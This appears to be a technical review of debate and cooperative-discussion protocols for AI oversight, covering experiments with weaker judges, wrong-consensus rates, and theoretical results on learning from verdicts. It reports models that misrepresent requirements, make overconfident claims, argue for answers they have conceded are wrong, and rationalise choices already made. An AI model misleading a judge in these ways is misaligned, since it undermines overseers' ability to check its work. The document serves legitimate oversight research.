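On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made the actor win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the strongest objections instead of random ones made no measurable difference to the actor's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. This suggests that the judge benefits from reading criticism, whether or not the objections are chosen for their strength.

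Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. An actor trained against a critic that didn't learn did no better than an actor with no critic, and sometimes did worse. The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten solutions can exploit a judge's mistakes on one question, but only an actor in training can discover a trick and refine it over thousands of questions, and a critic that doesn't learn can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover just 28 questions, and it says its method can't detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

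### Critics who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported results for five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs. They didn't train their debaters either, and their critic could side with the actor, so the game wasn't zero-sum. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then added three pairs on maths, and debate helped in two of them.

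The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that always agrees with an actor who is right 61% of the time would be 61% accurate but score only 0.38. In the first column of scores, the judge reads only the solution.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
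| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On maths, some of debate's apparent benefit comes from consultancy doing badly. For gpt-oss, debate is six points ahead of consultancy but level with showing the judge only the solution. The consultant's extra arguments made the judge too ready to agree. On logic, and for the larger Qwen pair on code, debate is well ahead of both alternatives.

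A reader of the post worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises a judge that leans towards one verdict. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures, which still show a benefit from debate, but a smaller one than the main figures suggest. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the gain over consultancy was 7.6 points in accuracy, compared with 14 in macro-F1. For both logic pairs, the gain was about 11 points in accuracy.

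In the original five pairs, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In every pair, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. A review of the transcripts found that, in the three successful pairs, judges had worked through the problem themselves in at least 90% of the debates where they reached a correct verdict. For gpt-oss on code, that share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

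These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how careful the judges were when the critic misled them. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Critics tend to make mistakes on harder questions, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that even their better judges often just accept the critic's view. Such deference is useful while the critic is honest and more capable than the judge, but it would be dangerous with a critic trained to win.

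Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairs from the first study, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first comment. This matches Arnesen and colleagues' finding for hidden stories. Only the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment benefited from the actor's reply, but those debaters had trained to use that turn.

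Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their format isn't adversarial. The critic got no reward for defeating the actor, so the experiment measures the value of a good second opinion. It doesn't show whether a critic with an incentive to disagree would give a better or worse one.

### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments use an AI judge, because training requires far more verdicts than people can provide. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared AI judges with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each copy had to defend one of two statements. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

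| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People improved the most, but they were still much less accurate than most of the AI judges and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and might be talked out of a right answer.

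This fits the pattern from the hidden-text experiments, where debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges with more to learn by prompting them to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by ten points and GPT-4o by seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 again did not improve. But the prompts told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

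Consultancy didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This group had started ten points higher than the debate group, however, which makes the two harder to compare. Pooling several people's verdicts after a debate worked better than relying on one person. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same method didn't significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Each panel consisted of copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

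## Do cooperating models help a weaker judge more?

A debater with a fixed position has to keep defending it even after seeing its own mistake. Two newer protocols make the models more cooperative in order to help the judge. In Disagreement Resolution, each model can adopt the other's answer. ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate) keeps two opposing sides but prompts both models to look for the truth. Both protocols use only prompts, so they don't show what models would learn from a shared reward.

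### Searching for the crux

Disagreement Resolution, published in 2026, is based on mediation, where a mediator helps two people settle a dispute instead of ruling for one of them. Two models advise a less capable judge. Each model first answers a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific conflict between the two solutions, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it decides whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither is convincing. It then keeps or changes its answer and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

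The advisers have up to five turns to agree or to narrow their dispute to the specific point on which it depends. The judge then reads their final positions and answers.

In one example, the advisers had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick an intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, although its calculation was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7 and doesn't involve a 6. On the first turn, each adopted the other's answer, and on the second, both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o accepted 3/7, and Claude kept it and finally listed the crux, whether the solution had to use all four numbers, as a conflict. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, the two would have agreed on 6 and stopped.

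A discussion can end in three ways. In a "truth consensus", both advisers settle on the right answer. In an "agreement trap", both settle on a wrong one. In a "disagreement collapse", they still disagree after the last turn and the judge has to choose. Let T be the probability of a truth consensus, D the probability of a disagreement collapse, and q the judge's chance of then choosing correctly. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on,

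P[ judge is right ] ≈ T + D × q

A debate with fixed positions always ends in disagreement, so T is 0, D is 1, and everything depends on q.

The test of the protocol used 620 very hard questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. One comparison was with debates, in which each adviser defended its first answer for five rounds. In another, the advisers argued for their answers without reading each other's arguments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the judges and three sets of questions.

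| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge with two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with the second pair but only 4.3 with the first, where it also did worse than two independent advisers. Comparing the other methods with the judge working alone makes them all look better than they are, because the judge alone had to choose from the full list of options. With advice, it chose between two candidates, one of which was right, so guessing would have scored 50%. On average, the debates did no better than guessing, so they didn't help the judges decide which adviser to believe.

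### A judge that accepts any agreement

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions. The judge accepted their answer in 605 of those 607, even though its instructions allowed it to overrule the advisers. Its accuracy implies that more than 200 of those accepted answers were wrong.

The designers suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between skilled opponents. But a judge that accepts almost every consensus isn't verifying much. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemma-3-4B as the judge changed Disagreement Resolution's accuracy by less than four points on every question set, but changed debate's accuracy by up to 22 points.

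The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two advisers persuade each other of the right answer. A developer who knew in advance which adviser was stronger on these questions could have scored 64.6% by using that adviser alone. Discussion scored 2.7 points higher than the stronger adviser alone with GLM and Kimi, but about eight points lower with GPT-4o and Claude.

A further test is more favourable to Disagreement Resolution. The designers removed questions until each adviser's initial answers were right about half the time, so that following either one would score around 50%. Disagreement Resolution then scored 59% and debate 42%, averaged over the same combinations of advisers, judges and questions. The advisers must therefore have moved towards the right answer more often than away from it, and not simply deferred to the stronger model.

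Disagreement Resolution beat debate only with the weakest judge. The designers added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. Disagreement Resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The formula accounts for this because a better judge has a higher q, which determines the result of a debate but hardly affects Disagreement Resolution when the advisers almost always agree. Disagreement Resolution is therefore attractive when the judge is very weak, but a developer can't make it much safer by finding a better judge.

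The designers also prove a guarantee based on calibration, which is how well an adviser's stated confidence matches its results. Let β be the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Using the larger of the two advisers' values,

P[ both advisers end up right ] ≥ 1 − 8β

The experiment treated high, medium and low confidence as 75%, 50% and 25%. On this scale, even an adviser that was highly confident and right every time would have a β of 0.0625, which gives a guarantee of only 50%. The real advisers' β was around 0.1 when they ended a turn with the right answer and around 0.5 when they ended with a wrong one. Averaged over all their turns, every adviser's β was above 0.2, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore useless.

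The proof also requires advisers to abandon answers they doubt, because an adviser that gives a wrong answer with 25% confidence is fairly well calibrated but still wrong. The designers assume that models follow instructions and reason reliably, in which case advisers would not keep such answers. GPT-4o's behaviour casts some doubt on this assumption, since it switched to the right answer in 50% of its turns and away from it in 36%.

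The experiment used only questions on which one adviser was right at first. This also limits the test, because it leaves out questions on which both advisers began with the same mistake, where an overseer most needs someone to object.

### Three kinds of debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues introduced ColMAD, a collaborative debate method, in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (2025) and reported that it outperformed competitive debate by 19%. Their 2026 revision, retitled *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compares three kinds of debate.

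In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned answer and tries to convince the judge. In consensus-seeking debate, which follows the procedure of Du and colleagues, the models revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, the models still defend opposite answers but are prompted to pursue "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". Each debater proposes two to four tests that could settle the question and applies them to both sides. It must also quote its evidence, acknowledge its opponent's strongest correct point, name a possible flaw in its own argument and state its confidence. A program checks the quotations against the source.

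The task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The responses were maths problems written to a set of requirements, checks of claims against evidence, and decisions about whether a question was answerable. The main measure was F2, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged responses that really contain errors) with recall (R, the share of responses with errors that get flagged) and gives more weight to recall:

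F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The table gives the average F2 over the three tasks, as a percentage. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better debater alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
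| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaborative debate scored highest of the three formats for every pair, but it led consensus-seeking debate by much less than it led competitive debate. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test ten times with the first four pairs, collaborative debate beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points and competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama debated each other, collaborative debate improved on the better debater by 2.6 and 2.1 points.

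The transcripts suggest that competitive and consensus-seeking debaters failed for different reasons. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed" without good evidence. Consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other almost word for word instead of checking the response themselves. When one model was much weaker, the stronger one sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. Collaborative debaters had all of these problems less often, but some still made overconfident claims.

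### What the error scores measure

About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contained errors, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F2 of about 89, higher than any score in the table.

Chen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally. Together, the F1 and F2 scores imply how many responses each protocol flagged. The counts below are for the maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

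| Other debater | Protocol | Flagged, of 87 with errors | Flagged, of 53 without errors | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Competitive | 56 | 28 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Collaborative | 87 | 48 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competitive | 30 | 4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Collaborative | 84 | 32 | 90.5 |

With Llama, the judge flagged 64% of the responses with errors and 53% of those without after competitive debate, a gap of 11 points. After collaborative debate, it flagged 100% and 91%, a gap of nine points. Collaborative debate scored 25 points higher on F2 because the judge flagged nearly everything, not because it got better at telling good responses from bad ones. With DeepSeek-R1, the gap grew from 27 points with competitive debate to 36 with collaborative debate, so collaboration did help the judge distinguish good responses from bad ones.

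Chen and colleagues reasonably chose F2 because missing an error can be harmful, but a supervisor learns little from hearing that 135 of 140 responses are wrong. Other measurements better support their view that collaboration improves the arguments. An independent rater found a larger share of supported claims in the collaborative transcripts than in the others. In debates between Llama and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative debate also identified some kinds of human-annotated errors more often than competitive debate did.

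Most of this has little bearing on weaker judges, because the judge was usually the same model as one of the debaters. In the one test with a weaker judge, two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated and Mistral-7B judged. The average F2 was 74.4 after collaborative debate and 53.2 after competitive debate, but GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 without any debate. Chen and colleagues give no score for Mistral-7B alone on these responses, so the test doesn't show how much either kind of debate helped it.

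ColMAD also skips the debate when the two models initially agree and returns their shared answer, whereas competitive debate ran on every response. Adding the same shortcut to competitive debate raised its scores, but they stayed below collaborative debate's. The shortcut saves computation, but if both models miss an error at the start, there is no debate that might reveal it.

### Best and worst equilibria

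Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two kinds. They compare the judge's lowest achievable error rate, V, after each kind of debate with R₀, the error rate of an ideal judge that sees only the models' initial answers and reasoning. For competitive debate, they define

V(competitive) = min over judges of [ max over equilibria of P[ judge is wrong ] ]

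For the other two, they define

V = min over judges of [ min over equilibria of P[ judge is wrong ] ]

They then derive the ordering

V(collaborative) ≤ V(consensus-seeking) ≤ R₀ = V(competitive)

The result for competitive debate comes from the theory of cheap talk, which studies messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff. Cheap-talk games can have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages have no connection to the truth. Neither debater gains by writing something informative if the judge ignores everything they write, and the judge has no reason to stop ignoring them while their messages are uninformative.

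But under these definitions, competitive debate is scored at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best. Suppose, for illustration, that an ideal judge is wrong 40% of the time without debate. Suppose also that competitive debate has a babbling equilibrium with a 40% error rate and an informative one with 10%, while the best equilibrium of consensus-seeking debate has 20%. Consensus-seeking debate then ranks higher, because its 20% is compared with competitive debate's 40%. Comparing the best equilibria would reverse the order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a worst case for competitive debate and is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge. The ordering is therefore a poor reason to expect competition to do worse in practice.

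The babbling argument also depends on the judge being unable to check what the debaters write. In the prime-counting game, the judge can test the last disputed number, so a debater can win by exposing a false claim, which breaks the babbling equilibrium. The theorems also assume an ideal judge, so they don't account for the limited reasoning that makes a weak judge need help.

Collaborative debate avoids babbling by definition, because its models receive a payoff equal to the information their messages provide about the right answer. They always gain by being informative when they can. A model can be prompted to behave this way, but prompting doesn't give it that payoff. Even the payoff doesn't require honesty. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always argues for the wrong answer provides as much information as one that always argues for the right answer, as long as the judge knows which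 kind of model it is, and a real judge might not know.

Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters to provide more information. But to measure how much a message reveals about the right answer, a developer would need labels, as in ACC-Collab, or a judge's verdicts in their place.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Unanimity is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models have read each other's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, comparing three copies of each in discussion with three copies that revised their answers alone the same number of times. Discussion improved accuracy over an initial vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, and made no clear improvement for the third. But for all three, the copies agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after revising alone,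 by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

They also measured how many independent opinions the three copies represented. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, the effective number of voters is

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The effective number of independent votes, n, is 3 when the three copies' errors are independent and 1 when the copies are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, n after twelve rounds was between 1.70 and 2.10 without discussion and between 1.02 and 1.07 with it, so a judge who counts three votes after such a discussion has only about one independent vote.

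The written reasoning may not show how the copies came to agree. In another test, Batra and colleagues stopped copies that were about to change their answers and made them answer before they wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the copies already gave the new answer in 65% of the changes made in discussion, compared with 22% of the changes made alone. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore justified a choice the model had already made. If this also happens in Disagreement Resolution, a judge can't assume that the arguments in the advisers' final positions changed their minds.

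Teams of different models have the same problem. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss 4,158 multiple-choice questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and 469 of those discussions (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in maths to 34.8% in law, and was 28.9% on a separate set of graduate-level science questions.

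A group can reach the wrong consensus even when one member starts with the right answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a team of Ministral-3-8B copies difficult arithmetic questions, at least one copy produced the right answer to 53.0% of them, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 2,677 records of discussions with a flawed group decision and found premature consensus in 1,913 of them. In 1,053, the models agreed because others did, or treated agreement itself as evidence.

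Friendlier relations between models can make them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which making these relations more positive raised the rate of wrong consensus on initially disputed questions from 11.2% to 32.0%. The models didn't become measurably more likely to abandon a correct majority, so the additional wrong agreements came mainly from groups that began with a wrong majority or three different answers.

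Wang and colleagues propose a way to catch some of these errors. Each model assigns a probability to every option, and a program averages the models' probabilities for each option and keeps those with an average above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the remaining options include the right one about 95% of the time. If more than one option remains, a person decides.

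This method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which flagged any answer with an average probability below 95%, did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The results varied widely by subject. In law, the first method flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so people would have to check almost all of them. In maths, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong answers. Because the threshold comes from labelled questions, the guarantee holds only for new questions that resemble them.

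### Persuasion or agreement

Supporters of cooperation can reply that fixed positions reward debaters for being persuasive even when they know their opponent is right. In a debate over the puzzle about making 24, GPT-4o conceded in the fourth round that its opponent's solution was valid. It still argued for 6, saying that fractions made the solution more complicated. In a cooperative discussion, it could have changed its answer. The argument didn't persuade this judge, but it might have persuaded a weaker one.

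In Irving and colleagues' proposal, however, fixed positions are meant to improve a model's opening answers through training. Two models prompted to debate without this training have the drawback of fixed positions but not the benefit, so neither protocol's success shows that cooperation would beat debate as a training method. Fixed positions also don't always hurt the judge, since they helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

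Supporters of debate can reply that agreement may hide a shared mistake. In Disagreement Resolution, the judge hears no opposing argument once the advisers agree. A zero-sum reward would encourage one of them to point out the mistake, but it can't help when neither has noticed it. Cooperative training might also help, since the critics in ACC-Collab became more willing to disagree. Neither Disagreement Resolution nor ColMAD adds a third model to argue against the answer that the first two agree on.

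Elasky and colleagues plan to train models with a mixture of cooperative and zero-sum incentives. When the actor and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither is rewarded, and both are penalized if they are wrong. Applying that penalty requires either a label or a judge that will reject a consensus. In the Disagreement Resolution experiment, GPT-4o-mini rejected a consensus twice in 607 discussions.

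## Could opposition slow the debaters' own learning?

Debaters trained on verdicts have to learn which arguments the judge accepts, and most of the theory of debate leaves this out. In their argument about optimal play, Irving and colleagues assume that each debater can already predict the verdict on any transcript. In Li and colleagues' sensitivity game, the debaters can look up the human's judgement on any question.

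*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies debaters that improve with practice, but each debater can consult an "oracle" that returns the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) uses a similar oracle for games in which only a few of an enormous number of moves make sense, just as few strings of words make a relevant argument. Both papers prove that play can approach a form of equilibrium without searching through every possible argument. Neither covers how debaters would learn what an unfamiliar judge accepts.

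Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) expect an AI's advantage over people to come more from what it has learned than from raw computing power, so they want a theory of debate that includes learning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters start with only a list of judges they might face. In some of the paper's games, opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers that cooperating debaters would correct. However, the researchers designed these games to show that this can happen, and the cooperating debaters are set up to aim for the right answer from the start.

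### Learning from verdicts alone

In each round, the debaters are given a question with two possible answers. One debater, the proposer, states an answer and argues for it. The other, the responder, replies, and they may continue for a fixed number of turns. The judge then chooses one answer. The debaters see the judge's choice but never the true answer.

The true answer is, by definition, the one a proposer could defend against every possible reply. A verdict can therefore be wrong even when the judge makes no error, because the proposer may have chosen a weak argument. The proposer makes a mistake when it states an answer other than the true one, whatever the verdict.

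A debater's loss is the number of rounds in which the verdict goes against it. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the game is zero-sum. A debater's regret is how much more it lost than it would have if it had known the judge. A proposer that knew the judge would never lose, because it could always give the true answer with an argument that no reply defeats. Its regret therefore equals its loss.

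A responder that knew the judge would still lose whenever the proposer did this. Lechner and colleagues call such rounds "irrefutable" and don't count them against the responder. If there are U of them,

responder's regret = responder's loss − U

They then prove that

mistakes ≤ proposer's regret + responder's regret

Suppose the proposer's answer is irrefutable in 70 of 100 rounds and the proposer loses 20 of the other 30, so its regret is 20. The responder could have won all 30 of those rounds but won only 20, so its regret is 10. The proposer gave the true answer in all 70 irrefutable rounds, so it made at most 30 mistakes, which is the sum of the two regrets. If both debaters keep their regret low, the proposer must therefore be right most of the time, even though neither debater ever sees a true answer.

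### A responder that plays along

Low loss does not guarantee this. To illustrate an example from Lechner and colleagues, suppose the question in every round is whether a tenant owes rent for June. The proposer answers yes or no and cites either the lease or a letter, one of which is decisive. If the proposer cites the decisive document, the judge rules correctly whatever the responder writes. Otherwise, the judge sides with the responder.

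The debaters don't know the true answer or which document is decisive, so they could be facing any of four judges. In fact, the tenant owes the rent and the lease is decisive.

| Proposer's answer and evidence | Verdict if the responder agrees | Verdict if the responder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, lease | Yes | Yes |
| No, lease | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, letter | Yes | No |
| No, letter | No | Yes |

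A sensible proposer minimizes its worst-case loss by picking one of the four combinations at random, keeping it as long as it wins, and switching to an untried one when it loses.

Suppose the responder also tries to minimise its worst-case loss. Its worst case is a proposer that answers "yes" and cites the lease from the first round onward, because the responder then loses every round whatever it does. All responder strategies therefore have the same worst-case loss, so a responder that always agrees counts as optimal.

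If the proposer starts with "no" and the letter, this agreeable responder lets it win, so the proposer never changes its answer and is wrong in every round. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. The proposer can also start with "no" and the lease, lose once, and then move to the letter, which raises its overall chance of getting stuck to one in three.

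Buhl and colleagues worry that debaters might deliberately leave good strategies untried. This proposer leaves the right one untried simply because it keeps winning.

A responder that always objects has no regret, because it loses only irrefutable rounds. Against it, the proposer loses with every combination except the right one. The proposer tries an average of one and a half wrong combinations first, but gives only one wrong answer on average, because "yes" with the letter loses even though "yes" is the true answer. Once it finds the right combination, the proposer always answers correctly.

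This is a good reason not to rank responders by their worst-case loss, but it is weak evidence against ordinary zero-sum training. In the table, objecting wins whenever agreeing does, and it also wins in the two rows where the proposer cites the letter. Like Kenton and colleagues' critic, a responder rewarded for each win would therefore learn to object if it ever tried objecting.

### A proposer that never learns

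Lechner and colleagues' second example aims to show that opposed debaters can fail even when both minimise their worst-case regret. The example has one main question and an unlimited number of side questions. The judge always rules correctly on the main question, whatever the debaters write, but the debaters don't know the answer at first.

The answer to every side question is "no", and the debaters know this. For each one, the proposer can choose either a sound argument, which guarantees a verdict of "no", or another argument, which lets the responder decide the verdict. The sound argument varies from question to question, so experience with one question doesn't help with the next.

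Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in this game. They answer "no" to all the side questions, guess once on the main question, and use the verdict to answer it correctly from then on.

An opposed proposer does worst when it faces a long run of new side questions and a responder that always objects. The proposer picks the unsound argument half the time, so it loses half the rounds even though all its answers are right. No strategy can do better in that situation, so the lowest possible worst-case regret over T rounds is T/2.

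A proposer can therefore ignore every verdict on the main question, keep guessing at random, and still count as optimal. It loses half of those rounds too, so its worst-case regret is still T/2. If the main question comes up 1,000 times in a row, this proposer makes about 500 mistakes, compared with at most one for the cooperating pair.

But a proposer that remembers the first verdict on the main question makes at most one mistake on it, and still has a worst-case regret of T/2 because the side questions are just as hard for it. So minimising worst-case regret allows the failure but doesn't cause it. In their introduction, Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as "impossible" for opposed debaters, but their proof doesn't establish this. Ordinary training would probably avoid the failure, since the right answer to the main question always wins and the wrong one never does.

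### Where the shared aim comes from

The comparison also gives the two pairs different goals. The cooperating debaters try to minimise mistakes, while the opposed ones try to minimise regret, which depends on verdicts. The cooperating pair has an advantage because its goal matches what the developer wants. But the developer can't create that goal simply by rewarding the models for avoiding mistakes, because that would require the true answers, which the protocol never reveals.

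A shared reward for convincing the judge wouldn't create this aim either. In the rent example, it would reward the responder for always agreeing.

Training on questions with labels, as in ACC-Collab, might produce two models that keep seeking the right answer when they learn only from a judge. The theorems assume models that already do this, so they give no reason to expect the training to work.

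### The fewest possible mistakes

Even if two models share this aim, there is a limit to how well they can learn from a judge. Lechner and colleagues measure this limit with the debate learning dimension. One of their constructions works like a hidden password. A small version has one question and twelve possible passwords. If the true answer is "no", the judge always rules "no". If it is "yes", one of the twelve is the secret password, and the judge rules "yes" only when a debater uses it.

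Two cooperating debaters can test two passwords per round, so they know the answer after six rounds. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" until then, they make at most three mistakes. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, because both answers remain possible until the debaters have tried all the passwords. The dimension of this game is therefore three.

In general, one can imagine the debaters playing against an environment that chooses the questions and the verdicts. At least one judge on the list must be consistent with every verdict so far. At the end, the environment picks whichever of the remaining judges makes the most of the proposer's answers wrong. The dimension is the number of mistakes it can force when both sides play as well as possible:

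max over the environment's plans of [ min over the debaters' choices of [ max over the remaining judges of the number of wrong answers ] ]

Lechner and colleagues prove that this equals the lowest limit on mistakes that deterministic cooperating debaters can guarantee. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a limit.

Their result resembles an older one about online learning, in which a learner predicts one answer at a time and sees the correct answer after each prediction. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a similar quantity gives the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its number of mistakes, as Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*.

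Unlike an online learner, which always knows how many mistakes it has made, the debaters have to keep a separate count for each answer that could be true. Suppose they have answered "yes", "no" and "yes" in the password game, and all three verdicts were "no". They have made two mistakes if the true answer is "no" and one if it is "yes", so their next answer should be "no", to make the counts equal.

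Opposition would probably slow this search. Lechner and colleagues don't analyse the password game with opposed debaters, but if each debater just tries to win the current round, the one who wants a "yes" verdict tries a new password, while the one who wants a "no" repeats a password that has already failed. They test about one new password per round instead of two, so the search takes about twice as long. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what the verdict will reveal, while opposed debaters have a reason to avoid an informative argument if it might lose them the round.

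The strategy that achieves the best limit considers every way the game could continue and needs a complete list of possible judges. No such list exists for human judges, so the dimension is better understood as a theoretical limit than as a training method.

### When some verdicts are faulty

So far, the judge has always followed its own rule. Now suppose it departs from the rule in up to k rounds, and the debaters can't tell which rounds.

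In the password game, ten faulty verdicts could hide the secret password the first ten times a debater used it. The debaters would have to try each of the twelve passwords eleven times before they could be sure that the answer was "no". That takes 66 rounds, and if they alternate their answers, 33 are wrong. In a version of the game with dimension d, the same strategy makes

d × (k + 1)

mistakes. Each fault therefore costs about d extra mistakes.

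Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a game in which no strategy can keep the number of mistakes from growing at least in proportion to k times d. Their proof treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely after a long run of "no" verdicts, although each such verdict makes "no" somewhat more likely. Correcting this roughly halves the proven minimum number of mistakes, but that minimum still grows in proportion to k times d.

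Ordinary online learning copes much better with faults. Filmus and colleagues show that with k faulty labels, the best expected number of mistakes is k plus a term that grows like

√(kd) + d

where d is now Littlestone's dimension. With 100 faults and a dimension of 10, that gives about 142 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,010 for the alternating strategy in the password game. Over 10,000 rounds, faults in 1% of the verdicts would make about 10% of the debaters' answers wrong.

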